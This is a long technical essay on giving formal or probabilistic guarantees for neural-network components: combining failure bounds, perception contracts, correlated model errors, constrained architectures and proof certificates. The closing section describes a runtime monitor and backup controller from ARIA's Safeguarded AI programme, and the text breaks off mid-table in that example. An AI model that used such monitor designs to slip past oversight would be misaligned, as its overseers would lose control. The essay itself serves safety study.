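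The main obstacle is the lack of a contract, which faster verifiers would not fix. The car's ψ fits on one line because distances and velocities have exact meanings. Nobody has written a comparable formula for following a user's instructions or giving honest advice. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to language and images, where correctness has no clear definition. A network that recognises traffic lights in camera images has the same problem, since nobody can specify exactly which arrays of pixels show a red light. For such networks, researchers often settle for a contract that holds with a measured probability.

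## What happens when a network meets its contract only with some probability?

If engineers can only measure how often a network meets its contract, they need to know how often the whole system will fail. The rules for combining contracts still apply to each run separately, so the system is safe in any run where every component meets its contract. It can fail only in runs where some component violates its contract, and engineers must then bound the probability of such a run.

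### How failure probabilities combine

A probabilistic contract is an ordinary contract plus a lower limit on the probability that the component meets it. One way to combine such contracts is the union bound, which caps the probability that at least one of several events occurs at the sum of their individual probabilities. If ten components each fail in 1% of runs, at most 10% of runs include a failure, however the failures are related. The figure is 9.6% if the failures are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 1% if all ten components fail in the same runs. A system that needs all ten to work therefore fails only slightly more often in the worst case than it would with independent failures, and less often if the failures tend to coincide.

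Small failure rates add up over time. Suppose the car's network violates its contract with probability 0.1% at each step, independently of earlier steps. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the drive gets longer. The proof that the car stays on the road depends on the network meeting its contract at every step, so it no longer guarantees this for unlimited time.

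A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a violation in a 1,000-step drive can use the union bound in reverse to get a permitted rate of 0.001% per step. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent tests with no failures. A longer drive needs a lower rate and therefore more tests, so no finite number of tests is enough for a drive of unlimited length.

It also matters whether the probability applies to each moment or to the whole run. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) puts probabilities inside the guarantee. In one example, a room's temperature must be comfortable with a probability above 80% at any time of day. If the room only just meets this at each of 24 hours, and the hours are independent, it is comfortable all day on about 0.5% of days. The paper's methods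 check such contracts and design controllers for linear systems whose random disturbances have a known form. A trained network's errors have no such known form, so their probabilities have to be estimated from tests.

### One bound from tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines test results with other evidence. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random environments, such as a road with varying weather and traffic. The user divides a system into components, which can range from simple code to black boxes, and writes contracts for them. A contract can refer to time, for example by requiring full braking at every step where the measured distance is too short.

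The tool accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets a contract:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates the system a fixed number of times, counts the failures, and calculates a lower bound on the probability of success at a chosen level of confidence.
- **Proofs.** If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of the contract, the probability is 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user can enter a probability and a confidence level directly, for example because a manufacturer guarantees a sensor's accuracy.

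Suppose that one contract holds with probability at least p₁, with confidence c₁, and another with probability at least p₂, with confidence c₂. Both then hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂. The probability bound is the union bound, stated for successes instead of failures, so it holds even if the components' failures depend on each other. Multiplying the confidence levels requires only that the evidence for each contract be produced independently, for example by two rounds of testing with separate random samples.

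Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule, called a weak merge, for splitting a contract by conditions. If a fraction q of all situations meets some condition, and the component succeeds with probability p₁ in those situations and p₂ in the rest, its overall probability of success is qp₁ + (1 − q)p₂. If a proof shows that the component always succeeds in the first group, p₁ is 1 and the team can do all its testing on the second.

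The first case study is an emergency brake that has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and the system uses the median. The team assumes that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median is also accurate to within 0.1 metres, whatever the camera reports, because two of the three readings are. A Lean proof covers this case, which makes up about 35% of situations. Another proof shows that the software brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. The team assumes that full braking then slows the car as intended with a probability of at least 99%.

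Each method in the comparison gets eight hours of simulation. The baseline tests the sensors in all conditions and uses the same proofs and assumptions for the rest of the car.

| | Baseline | With the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in valid tests | 220 of 3,594 | 197 of 3,643 |
| Further situations covered by proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Lower bound for the measured distance | 92.55% | 95.59% |
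| Assumed lower bound for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The formula above gives the bounds for the whole car, for example 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. Both bounds hold with 99.8% confidence.

The gain of three percentage points is less convincing than it looks. If the sensors never failed in the situations covered by the proof, the overall failure rate would be 197 in 5,519, or 3.6%. But the failure rate measured for the baseline on the same mix of situations was 6.1%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the simulated sensors violated the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two sets of tests differed in some other way. With a failure rate of 3.6%, the baseline would have reached about 94.4%, nearly as high as the more elaborate method.

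The second case study gives cleaner evidence. A drone flies along a wall in variable wind and has to stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the ground. Proofs and assumed sensor guarantees cover the 53% of situations with good satellite reception and limited wind. No simulated flight failed. After n tests without a failure, one can be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is at most about 6.9/n. The baseline tested the whole drone in 1,752 flights, which gives a success rate of at least 99.61%. The method that uses the proofs ran 1,738 flights and counted 1,980 further situations as proved, which gives 99.81%. Adding the proofs had the same effect as doubling the number of tests. Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, whereas the handwritten proofs for the brake took the team a long time.

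Neither case study contains a trained network. The brake's "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error, and the drone's sensors work similarly. The studies test the method for combining evidence, and that method should also work for a network if the simulator can produce realistic images. All the bounds apply to simulated runs of limited length.

### What does the rest of the system need from perception?

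Nobody can specify the correct output for every possible camera image, so one solution is a perception contract, which leaves out the image and limits only the difference between the network's estimate and the truth. In the crosswind example, the limit of 0.25 on sensor error would be a perception contract if the sensor were a camera and a network that processed its images. The proof about the car would stay the same, but someone would have to show that the limit holds for every image the camera might take.

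*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a requirement automatically from the rest of the system. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The controller uses these estimates to steer straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the taxiway's direction.

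The method first models the controller and the aircraft as a machine with finitely many states, and lets the network return any estimate at any time. It marks every state in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule. It then works backwards, marking the states from which the aircraft could break a rule before the network's next estimate could prevent it. It forbids the estimates that lead to marked states. The remaining sequences of estimates make up the weakest assumption. A camera and network keep the modelled aircraft safe exactly when they produce only these sequences.

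With three ranges for the position and three for the heading, the machine has 99 states. A version of the requirement written only in terms of the network's estimates has seven. With 101 ranges for the position, the machine has 92,709 states and the requirement has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

The weakest assumption can be much easier to meet than a demand for correct estimates. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and heading further right. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the network may return any of those three. The team measured how often TaxiNet returns each estimate on 11,108 test images. In this situation, it reports the correct position 60.2% of the time and the correct heading 51.6% of the time. If the two errors are independent, as the team's probabilistic model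 assumes, position and heading are both correct only 31% of the time, but the aircraft turns left 74% of the time.

That still leaves a 26% chance of breaking a safety rule in this situation. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate that, for both networks they tried, the chance of violating the seven-state requirement tends towards 100% as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for the more accurate network. So deriving the right contract does not prevent failures from accumulating.

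The taxiing model treats the measured frequencies as exact. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) account for the fact that the frequencies come from a limited number of images. They divide the system's possible states into small square tiles and calculate an interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile. A program then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with these intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

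In one experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using only noisy estimates of the target's position. With 200 estimates for each of 576 tiles and α = 5%, the method guarantees at least a 69% probability of success from the starting corner. Such bounds can be very loose. In a related test, the bound was 58%, but all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. The bound also depends heavily on tile size. In another comparison, it rose from 3.6% with tiles of side 1 to 99.98% with tiles of side 0.5.

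Peper and colleagues also applied the method to a real vision network, which estimates a simulated car's position from noisy pictures as the car tries to climb a hill. They report a guaranteed success rate of 99.9% when the car is already close to the top and moving at almost full speed. They name scalability as the main limitation, because finer tiles quickly make the model too large to check.

The confidence level claimed for the published algorithm also seems too high. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile, so all the intervals for that tile are correct with at least 95% confidence. But the guarantee requires the intervals for all 576 tiles to be correct at once. The union bound then limits the probability of an error only to 576 × 5%, which is far above 100%, so it gives no confidence in the whole model. Dividing α by the number of tiles as well would solve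 the problem, but it would widen the intervals and weaken the bounds.

Peper and colleagues also consider new environments. They use new data to calculate the probability that the network's error rates still fall within the old intervals. For a typical tile, this probability was between 65% and 78% when the environment stayed the same and 0% when they introduced a large bias into the estimates. The guarantee then has three numbers, one each for the training data, the system's behaviour and the match with the new environment.

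### Failures with a common cause

In the usual categories of random processes, a morphism assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. Placing two boxes side by side multiplies their probabilities, so if each box fails 1% of the time, both fail 0.01% of the time. Drawing two boxes that share no wires therefore means assuming that they fail independently.

A modeller can represent a common cause by adding a box for it and connecting it to both components. If fog occurs 1% of the time and blinds two cameras, a diagram with a fog box correctly gives a 1% chance that both cameras fail. But the modeller has to know about the common cause, and for two networks it may be a gap in their training data that nobody has noticed.

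The perception models described above make a similar assumption about time. At each step, they draw a new error that depends only on the system's current state. But a low sun can spoil every picture for several minutes, and an aircraft that would recover from one bad estimate may not recover from a hundred similar ones in a row.

Dependence between failures is most harmful when designers add redundant components to reduce the failure rate. Suppose three components each fail 1% of the time and the system follows the majority, so it fails when at least two components fail.

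| How the failures are related | The majority fails |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% |
| A common cause makes all three fail 0.1% of the time; other failures are independent | 0.12% |
| All three always fail together | 1% |
| Exactly two fail whenever any do | 1.5% |

In the second row, only a tenth of each component's failures have a common cause, yet the majority vote fails four times as often as with full independence. The last row shows that a majority vote can be less reliable than a single component. Testing each component separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each component fails 1% of the time in every row.

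### Do language models make independent errors?

Developers often ask several language models the same question and take the most common answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

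Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since good models that give the same correct answer would then all count as wrong. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, so their figures do not measure how often two models fail together.

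Other results show that joint failures are common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 paper, tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and reports that all 37 were wrong on 160 of them. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model reached 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models failed, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the models share.

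### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked well on a task with a different kind of error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system, MAKER, gives the model the current position, the previous move and a correct strategy for the whole puzzle. It prompts the model for the next move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

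Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that there is only one competing wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

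1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of success. Without voting, success would be almost impossible. If p is only 99%, the chance of success is 34% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks remain feasible.

With k = 3, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, made every move correctly. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never made a mistake on the same step twice, but in the full task the votes were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two they expected. Discarding such replies removed some of these shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

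The formula works only if p is above 50% at every step, not just on average. If the model gives the right answer to some step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when k is 3. Raising k lowers that percentage further. One such step among a million would probably ruin the whole solution.

The Towers of Hanoi run had no such step, plausibly because the model had a complete strategy and only needed to apply it. Its errors were mostly slips that disappeared when it tried again. The legal questions tested knowledge, and asking again does not help a model that has learned something false. MAKER is good evidence that voting removes slips, but a guarantee for another task would require showing that the model's most likely answer is correct at every step.

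### Distances between behaviours

Some category theorists are developing methods for calculating with errors directly. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, lists several projects funded by Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One, led by Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa, is meant to provide techniques for "establishing quantitative bounds on black-box behaviours". Another, led by Sam Staton at Oxford, studies imprecise probability, which uses ranges instead of single values. For example, if nobody knows how the ten components' failures are related, the chance that at least one fails can only be placed between 1% and 10%.

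Distances between random processes can be added to bound the error of a whole chain. Suppose each box in a chain differs from an ideal version by at most ε, meaning that for every input, the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε. Replacing one box with its ideal version changes the chain's final probabilities by at most ε, because the later boxes cannot increase the difference between two distributions. Replacing all n boxes, one at a time, therefore changes them by at most nε. Ten boxes with an ε of 1% give a bound of 10%, the same as the union bound, but 1,000 boxes with an ε of 0.1% give 100%, which guarantees nothing.

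Small numerical errors are easier to control if the rest of the system reduces them. A machine that follows x′ = 0.5x halves any existing error at each step. If a network adds an error of at most 0.01 at each step, the total never exceeds 0.02. But the limit of 0.01 has to hold at every step, so this argument does not cover a network that is usually accurate and occasionally very wrong.

Recent categorical work on distances does not yet address this problem. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for deriving distances from string diagrams, the drawings of boxes and wires that represent morphisms in a monoidal category. It extends a general approach from *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024). The distances are between finite machines that can have several possible next steps. Two machines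 that behave alike for n steps but not for n + 1 are 2⁻ⁿ apart. The rules are sound and complete, meaning they derive every correct bound and no incorrect ones.

This distance is a poor measure of safety because it gives little weight to late differences. A controller that matches a safe one for 20 steps and then drives off the road is only about 0.000001 away from it, while one whose first output differs harmlessly is at the maximum distance of 1. The rules also need a finite diagram of each machine's behaviour, which nobody has for a large network. They cover machines with several possible steps but not yet machines with probabilities, although Różowski and colleagues present them as preparation for more quantitative models.

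### String diagrams with probabilities

Kazuki Watanabe, Ichiro Hasuo and others have developed string diagrams for Markov decision processes, where someone chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (2023), Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues represent a large process as boxes with entrances and exits, solve each box separately, and combine the solutions along the diagram.

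One number per box is generally not enough. Suppose a robot can leave a room by the left door with 90% probability or by the right door with 95% probability, depending on its route, and otherwise gets stuck. If its chance of then reaching its goal is 90% from the left door and 80% from the right, the left route is better (81% against 76%). If those two chances are swapped, the right route is better (85.5% against 72%). The solution for the room therefore has to include both options. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) describes such trade-offs with Pareto curves, which contain every option that no other option beats at every exit.

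The approach can also handle some requirements that have no time limit. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) presents methods for checking whether a system can, with probability 1, keep returning to certain states forever. For example, a robot might need to keep returning to its charging station.

These methods calculate how failures accumulate across a system, but only when the probabilities inside every box are known. For a trained network, those probabilities would have to come from tests, like TaxiNet's error rates. The calculation would treat the estimates as exact and the boxes' random choices as independent, so a wrong estimate or a common cause of failures missing from the model would make the final probability wrong.

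## Can a network be built or trained so that it must meet its contract?

Engineers can build some contracts into a network's architecture, so that the network meets them whatever its weights are. For many other contracts, they can only train the network towards meeting the contract and then check whether it does.

### A controller that cannot break its contract

The car's contract requires the controller's output to be within 1.25 of the target −2s′ + s. Suppose the controller has the form

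f(s′, s) = −2s′ + s + 1.24·tanh(N(s′, s))

where N is any network that takes the two readings and returns a number. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so f is never more than 1.24 from the target. The contract holds for every N, trained or random, and the earlier proof then keeps the car on the road. What was a behavioural guarantee about f is now a structural guarantee about N, and engineers can retrain N without proving anything again. The factor is 1.24 because a computer may round tanh of a large number to exactly 1, and the contract requires a deviation strictly below 1.25.

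This approach works only if the designer already knows a safe controller. The formula −2s′ + s alone keeps the car within 1.75 of the middle, and the worst possible N widens this to 2.99. The network therefore contributes nothing to safety and can only improve something else. For example, it could learn to steer more gently, because N can cancel any target between −1.24 and 1.24 and leave the car's velocity unchanged.

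A designer can also let the network compute any number and add a final layer that moves that number into the permitted range. If the network always computes 0 and the readings are 1.2 and 0, the layer would change the 0 to −1.16. With several outputs, the contract describes a region instead of a range. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses such a layer, called HardNet, which computes the correction with a formula. HardNet allows at most as many linear constraints as there are outputs. Networks with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

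Other designs allow more kinds of contract. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit on the number of linear constraints. It trains the layer together with the rest of the network, because adding a correction only after training can worsen the network's performance. *Pinet* (2025) handles convex regions, which have no dents or holes, and *SOC-Net* (2026) handles constraints such as a limit on the length of a vector. The problem is harder when the permitted region is split into separate pieces, as when a robot facing a pillar may go left or right but not straight ahead. *ShardNet* (2026) uses a classifier to choose among the pieces. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints with repeated small corrections. Under certain conditions, these bring the output as close to the permitted region as the designer likes, though not necessarily inside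 it, so a strict contract needs a small safety margin.

All these layers need an explicit description of the permitted outputs for each input, and every input must have at least one. They therefore cannot help the traffic-light classifier, which has no such description.

### Invariant preferences

In 2024, Hedges made a more ambitious proposal in an essay for the CyberCat Institute, *Learning with Invariant Preferences*. Designers already build facts about a network's inputs into its architecture. A convolutional network, for example, responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in an image. Hedges wants architectures that constrain a system's actions, so that whatever it learns, it tries to bring about certain states of the world and avoid others, as chosen by the designer. The car's controller is a simple example, since it steers towards the middle of the road for every N.

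The essay proposes research and does not present such an architecture. Hedges expects the work to begin with how preference, which an agent's actions optimise, relates to loss, which training optimises.

Hedges also raises the serious objection that an agent that cannot observe everything has to act on an internal model of the world, so built-in preferences make it only as safe as that model is accurate. For example, suppose the car's sensor always reads 4 too low. The controller steers until the reading is 0, so with no wind and N = 0 the car settles at position 4, off the road, while meeting its contract at every step. Hedges adds that an agent might systematically deceive itself, as many people do. To get an accurate model, he considers having the agent learn it with provably accurate methods or having people write it by hand, and he is more optimistic about learning.

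Hedges had no funding for the project at the time, and it appears not to have produced an architecture with invariant preferences since. The closest published work is the 2024 paper by Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, which describes how existing algorithms learn but doesn't describe how to fix an agent's preferences in advance.

### Networks that compose by construction

Category theory has produced working networks with a different built-in property. In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) builds networks for which two routes through a diagram always agree, whereas CycleGAN's designers could only encourage agreement.

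The task is to draw closed loops on a surface. The input is a word such as abba, where a means going around the surface once in one direction and b means going around it in another. Each letter has its own small network, which draws a loop that starts and ends at a fixed point. The system, D, then joins these loops end to end, an operation written ⊕. For any words w₁ and w₂,

D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂)

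This makes D a monoidal functor. The equation holds for every setting of the weights and every word length because the joining step involves no learning. Sargsyan proved it in Agda.

The equation does not guarantee that the individual loops are well drawn, so Sargsyan tested their accuracy on three surfaces. The networks trained on words of at most two letters and then drew words of up to ten. At ten letters, the joined networks' error was 2 to 5.5 times lower than the best alternative's. On a surface made of two touching circles, the joined networks drew every segment on the correct circle, compared with 14% for a transformer.

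The theory predicts a constant error per letter, but on the touching circles this error rose from 0.002 for two-letter words to 0.054 for ten-letter words. This may be because the software reduces every drawing to 64 points, however long the word is. The equation does not account for this step.

Some different words should also give equivalent loops. On a Klein bottle, for example, going around b reverses the direction of a. An extra learned part handles this rule. It cut the error on affected words from 1.52 to 0.82, but the Agda proof does not cover this part.

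Sargsyan also argues that no network with softmax attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions, can both satisfy the equation and treat equivalent words alike, but this is too strong. If the weights that carry information between positions are zero, a network that gives every letter a loop that never leaves its starting point meets both conditions. Sargsyan also holds transformers to a stricter standard than the joined networks, because transformers must give identical loops for equivalent words, while the joined networks need only give loops that can be deformed into each other.

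Building composition into the architecture helps only if the task is compositional. If the right output for one part depends on its neighbours, the architecture cannot produce it. Sargsyan acknowledges that nobody has yet described natural language in a form suitable for this construction.

### Turning a formula into a loss

When engineers cannot build a contract into the architecture, they can train the network towards it. They use a differentiable logic, which translates a formula into a loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, translate "x ≤ y" into x − y, which is positive only when the statement is false. If r is the network's deviation from the target, the car's contract is, apart from the strict inequality, "r ≤ 1.25 and −r ≤ 1.25". Its two halves become

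a = r − 1.25

b = −r − 1.25

The literal translation of "and" is the larger of these numbers. But the maximum depends on only one of them at a time, so training gets no information about the other. Flinkow and colleagues use a smooth version instead:

(1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

The result always depends on both numbers and approaches the maximum as p grows. If r is 1, the maximum is −0.25, and the smooth version gives −0.12 for p = 1 and −0.25 for p = 5.

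An earlier theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas shows that no operation for combining two numbers can respond to both, give the same result however a longer list is grouped, and return a number unchanged when combining it with itself. Quantitative linear logic (QLL) gives up the last property to keep its loss smooth, so stating the same condition twice raises the loss by (log 2)/p, or about 0.14 for p = 5.

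Training searches near each example for the input with the highest loss, then uses gradient descent to change the weights and reduce the loss there. The total loss includes the usual loss for wrong predictions, so the network also learns its main task.

A low loss does not prove that the network meets its contract, because the search may miss the worst input. Flinkow and colleagues measured how much this matters for networks that recognise handwritten digits. The property required the correct digit to stay the top answer when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. The table gives averages over five training runs. The verifier, Marabou, had 30 seconds per image.

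| Logic used in training | Correct on ordinary images | Search finds no violation | Verifier proves the property | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The network trained with Gödel logic, which uses the literal maximum and minimum, had violations for 99.6% of the images the verifier examined, although it looks the safest in the search. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the loss in Gödel logic and DL2 becomes flat once an input satisfies the property, so it gives the search no direction toward a violation. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects a weak search. QLL's loss keeps falling below zero, which gives the search a direction even where the property holds.

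QLL did best on every property tested, but its results varied widely. The 46% figure has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the five runs. For networks that read the faces of dice, the verifier proved the property for only 14.7% of images, even with QLL.

### What quantitative logic adds

DL2 came with a theorem that its loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true. In practice training almost never reaches exactly 0, so the theorem does not explain why a loss of 0.1 should be better than a loss of 2. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, give every value of the loss a logical meaning. In their logic a proof has a numerical strength, and a formula's degree of provability is the strength of its best proof. They show that, with the network's outputs as axioms,

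degree of provability = e^(−loss)

A loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1, and a loss of 0.1 to about 0.9. Reducing the loss always makes the formula more provable. The mathematics comes from enriched category theory, in which the value of "A implies B" can be a number instead of just true or false.

The theorem covers one input at a time, but the car's contract concerns every pair of readings in a range, and QLL cannot yet express "for every" over infinitely many values. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as an open problem for quantitative logics in general. Flinkow and colleagues also have no theorem that a low loss after training guarantees that the network meets its contract, so they still need the verifier. The practical benefit is that Vehicle can use the same contract for both training and verification.

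### Certificates that a network proposes

For the car, people found both the contract and the conditions for a safe state. For a more complicated system, a second network can propose a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, and a checker can test it.

For example, the earlier pair x′ = 0.5x + 0.6y and y′ = 0.5y − 0.6x is stable, although separate limits on x and y cannot prove it. Suppose a network proposes the function V = |x| + |y|, which would have to shrink at every step. The checker finds a counterexample: the state (1, 0) moves to (0.5, −0.6), and V rises from 1 to 1.1. The network then trains on this state as well, and might next propose

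V = |x| + |y| + 0.7|x + y| + 0.7|x − y|

This V always lies between 2.4 and 2.6 times the state's distance from (0, 0). Each step reduces the distance to 78% of its old value, so V falls to at most 85% of its old value and the certificate is valid. A network with eight ReLUs can represent V exactly, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

The proof relies only on the checker and the equations, so it does not matter how the network found V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the general pattern as a proof rule, which lists the conditions, and a function that meets them. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) explains that such conditions suit networks because gradient descent can reduce violations and a symbolic program can check what remains. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates, which an automated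 solver or Lean then checks.

If the certificate and the controller are both networks, the checker is usually a network verifier, so the size limits described earlier apply. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

### Composing policies with certificates

Random disturbances can make V rise even in a good system, so V need only fall on average. Such a function is called a supermartingale. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses one to bound the probability that a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe region. Its V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least some number λ in the unsafe region. Until the system reaches the target or the unsafe region, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step.

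The average of V therefore never exceeds 1. If the system entered the unsafe region with probability q, that alone would contribute at least qλ to the average, so q is at most 1/λ. Since V cannot fall forever, the system reaches the target with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 99% when λ = 100.

Žikelić and colleagues improve the bound by accounting for how long a failure takes. Suppose V falls by at least 1% per step on average and can rise by at most 0.5 in any step. Then V takes at least 198 steps to rise from 1 to 100, and the bound improves to 99.86%.

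They then split a long task into stages and train a separate policy (a network that chooses actions) and a certificate for each. In their test, an agent moves through a square divided into nine rooms while random noise disturbs each step. The state is just the agent's two coordinates. A single policy for the whole route between opposite corners sometimes hit a wall, and the method found no certificate for it. Splitting the route into three stages gave certified success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, or about 33% for the whole route.

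Multiplying the stages' probability bounds is valid because each certificate covers every state in which its stage can begin, and the noise at each step is independent of the past. The stages fit together like contracts in a cascade, since each policy assumes it starts in the region that the previous one guarantees to reach. The union bound would have given only 8%. The agent hit no walls in the plotted runs of the composed policy, so its true success rate is probably well above 33%.

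Žikelić and colleagues describe this as the first method to guarantee such multi-stage tasks in systems with random disturbances and no time limit. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the certificates to a wider class of properties, including those that require something to happen again and again forever. *VeRecycle* (2025) adapts old certificates to changes in part of the environment. If the floor in one room becomes slippery, it calculates what each certificate still guarantees no matter what changes within that room. Engineers can then reuse the stages that the change affects least.

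### Many agents at once

Splitting a task into stages does not help when hundreds of vehicles move at once, because a single certificate would need all their states as inputs. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) considers string stability, which means that a disturbance such as sudden braking does not grow as it passes down a line of vehicles. It finds that training alone is often too cautious or gives no formal guarantee, so its method feeds a verifier's counterexamples back into training.

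Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and a second function to certify that it avoids collisions. Each agent's controller uses only its own state and those of a limited number of neighbours, however large the team. For two agents, the Lyapunov conditions could have the same form as the earlier linear loop, where each agent's V decays at a rate equal to its current value but the other agent can add up to c times the other agent's V to its rate of change. As before, c must be less than 1. The general condition concerns the matrix of all these coefficients. With c = 0.6, two agents meet the condition, but three agents that all affect one another do not, because when their V values are equal, each can gain up to 1.2 times V from the others and loses only V.

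Zhou and colleagues handle larger teams by transferring controllers and certificates from small systems to larger ones with the same local structure. They tested this in simulations of robot teams and lines of vehicles. Their conditions allow for some error in the model of how the agents move, but the method still needs a model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that compositional certificates usually require exact equations for the system, which engineers often do not have, and reviews methods that use measured data instead.

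## Can the network stay unverified if its outputs are checked?

A simple program can often check whether a network's latest output meets its contract, even when nobody can prove that the network always meets it. A runtime monitor is a trusted program that makes this check while the system runs and replaces any output that fails. Engineers can then use the network without proving anything about it, as long as they have a safe replacement for any rejected output.

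### A monitor for the car

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis for the ARIA programme of that name, describes a control system made of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Engineers certify the behaviour of the three together, so the main controller can be an unverified network.

In the car, the network receives the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns an output u. The monitor checks the contract for these three numbers:

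|u + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

If the inequality holds, the monitor passes u to the steering. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's output, −2s′ + s, which is the target and so always meets the contract. The steering receives a permitted value in both cases, so the earlier proof shows that the car stays on the road for every network. The proof uses only the size of each deviation from the target, so it holds even if the network has a memory or gives random outputs.

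The network that always returns 0 illustrates how the monitor works. As before, the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction at each step, and the sensor is perfect.

| Step | Wind speed | Position | Target | Network's output | Sent to the steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
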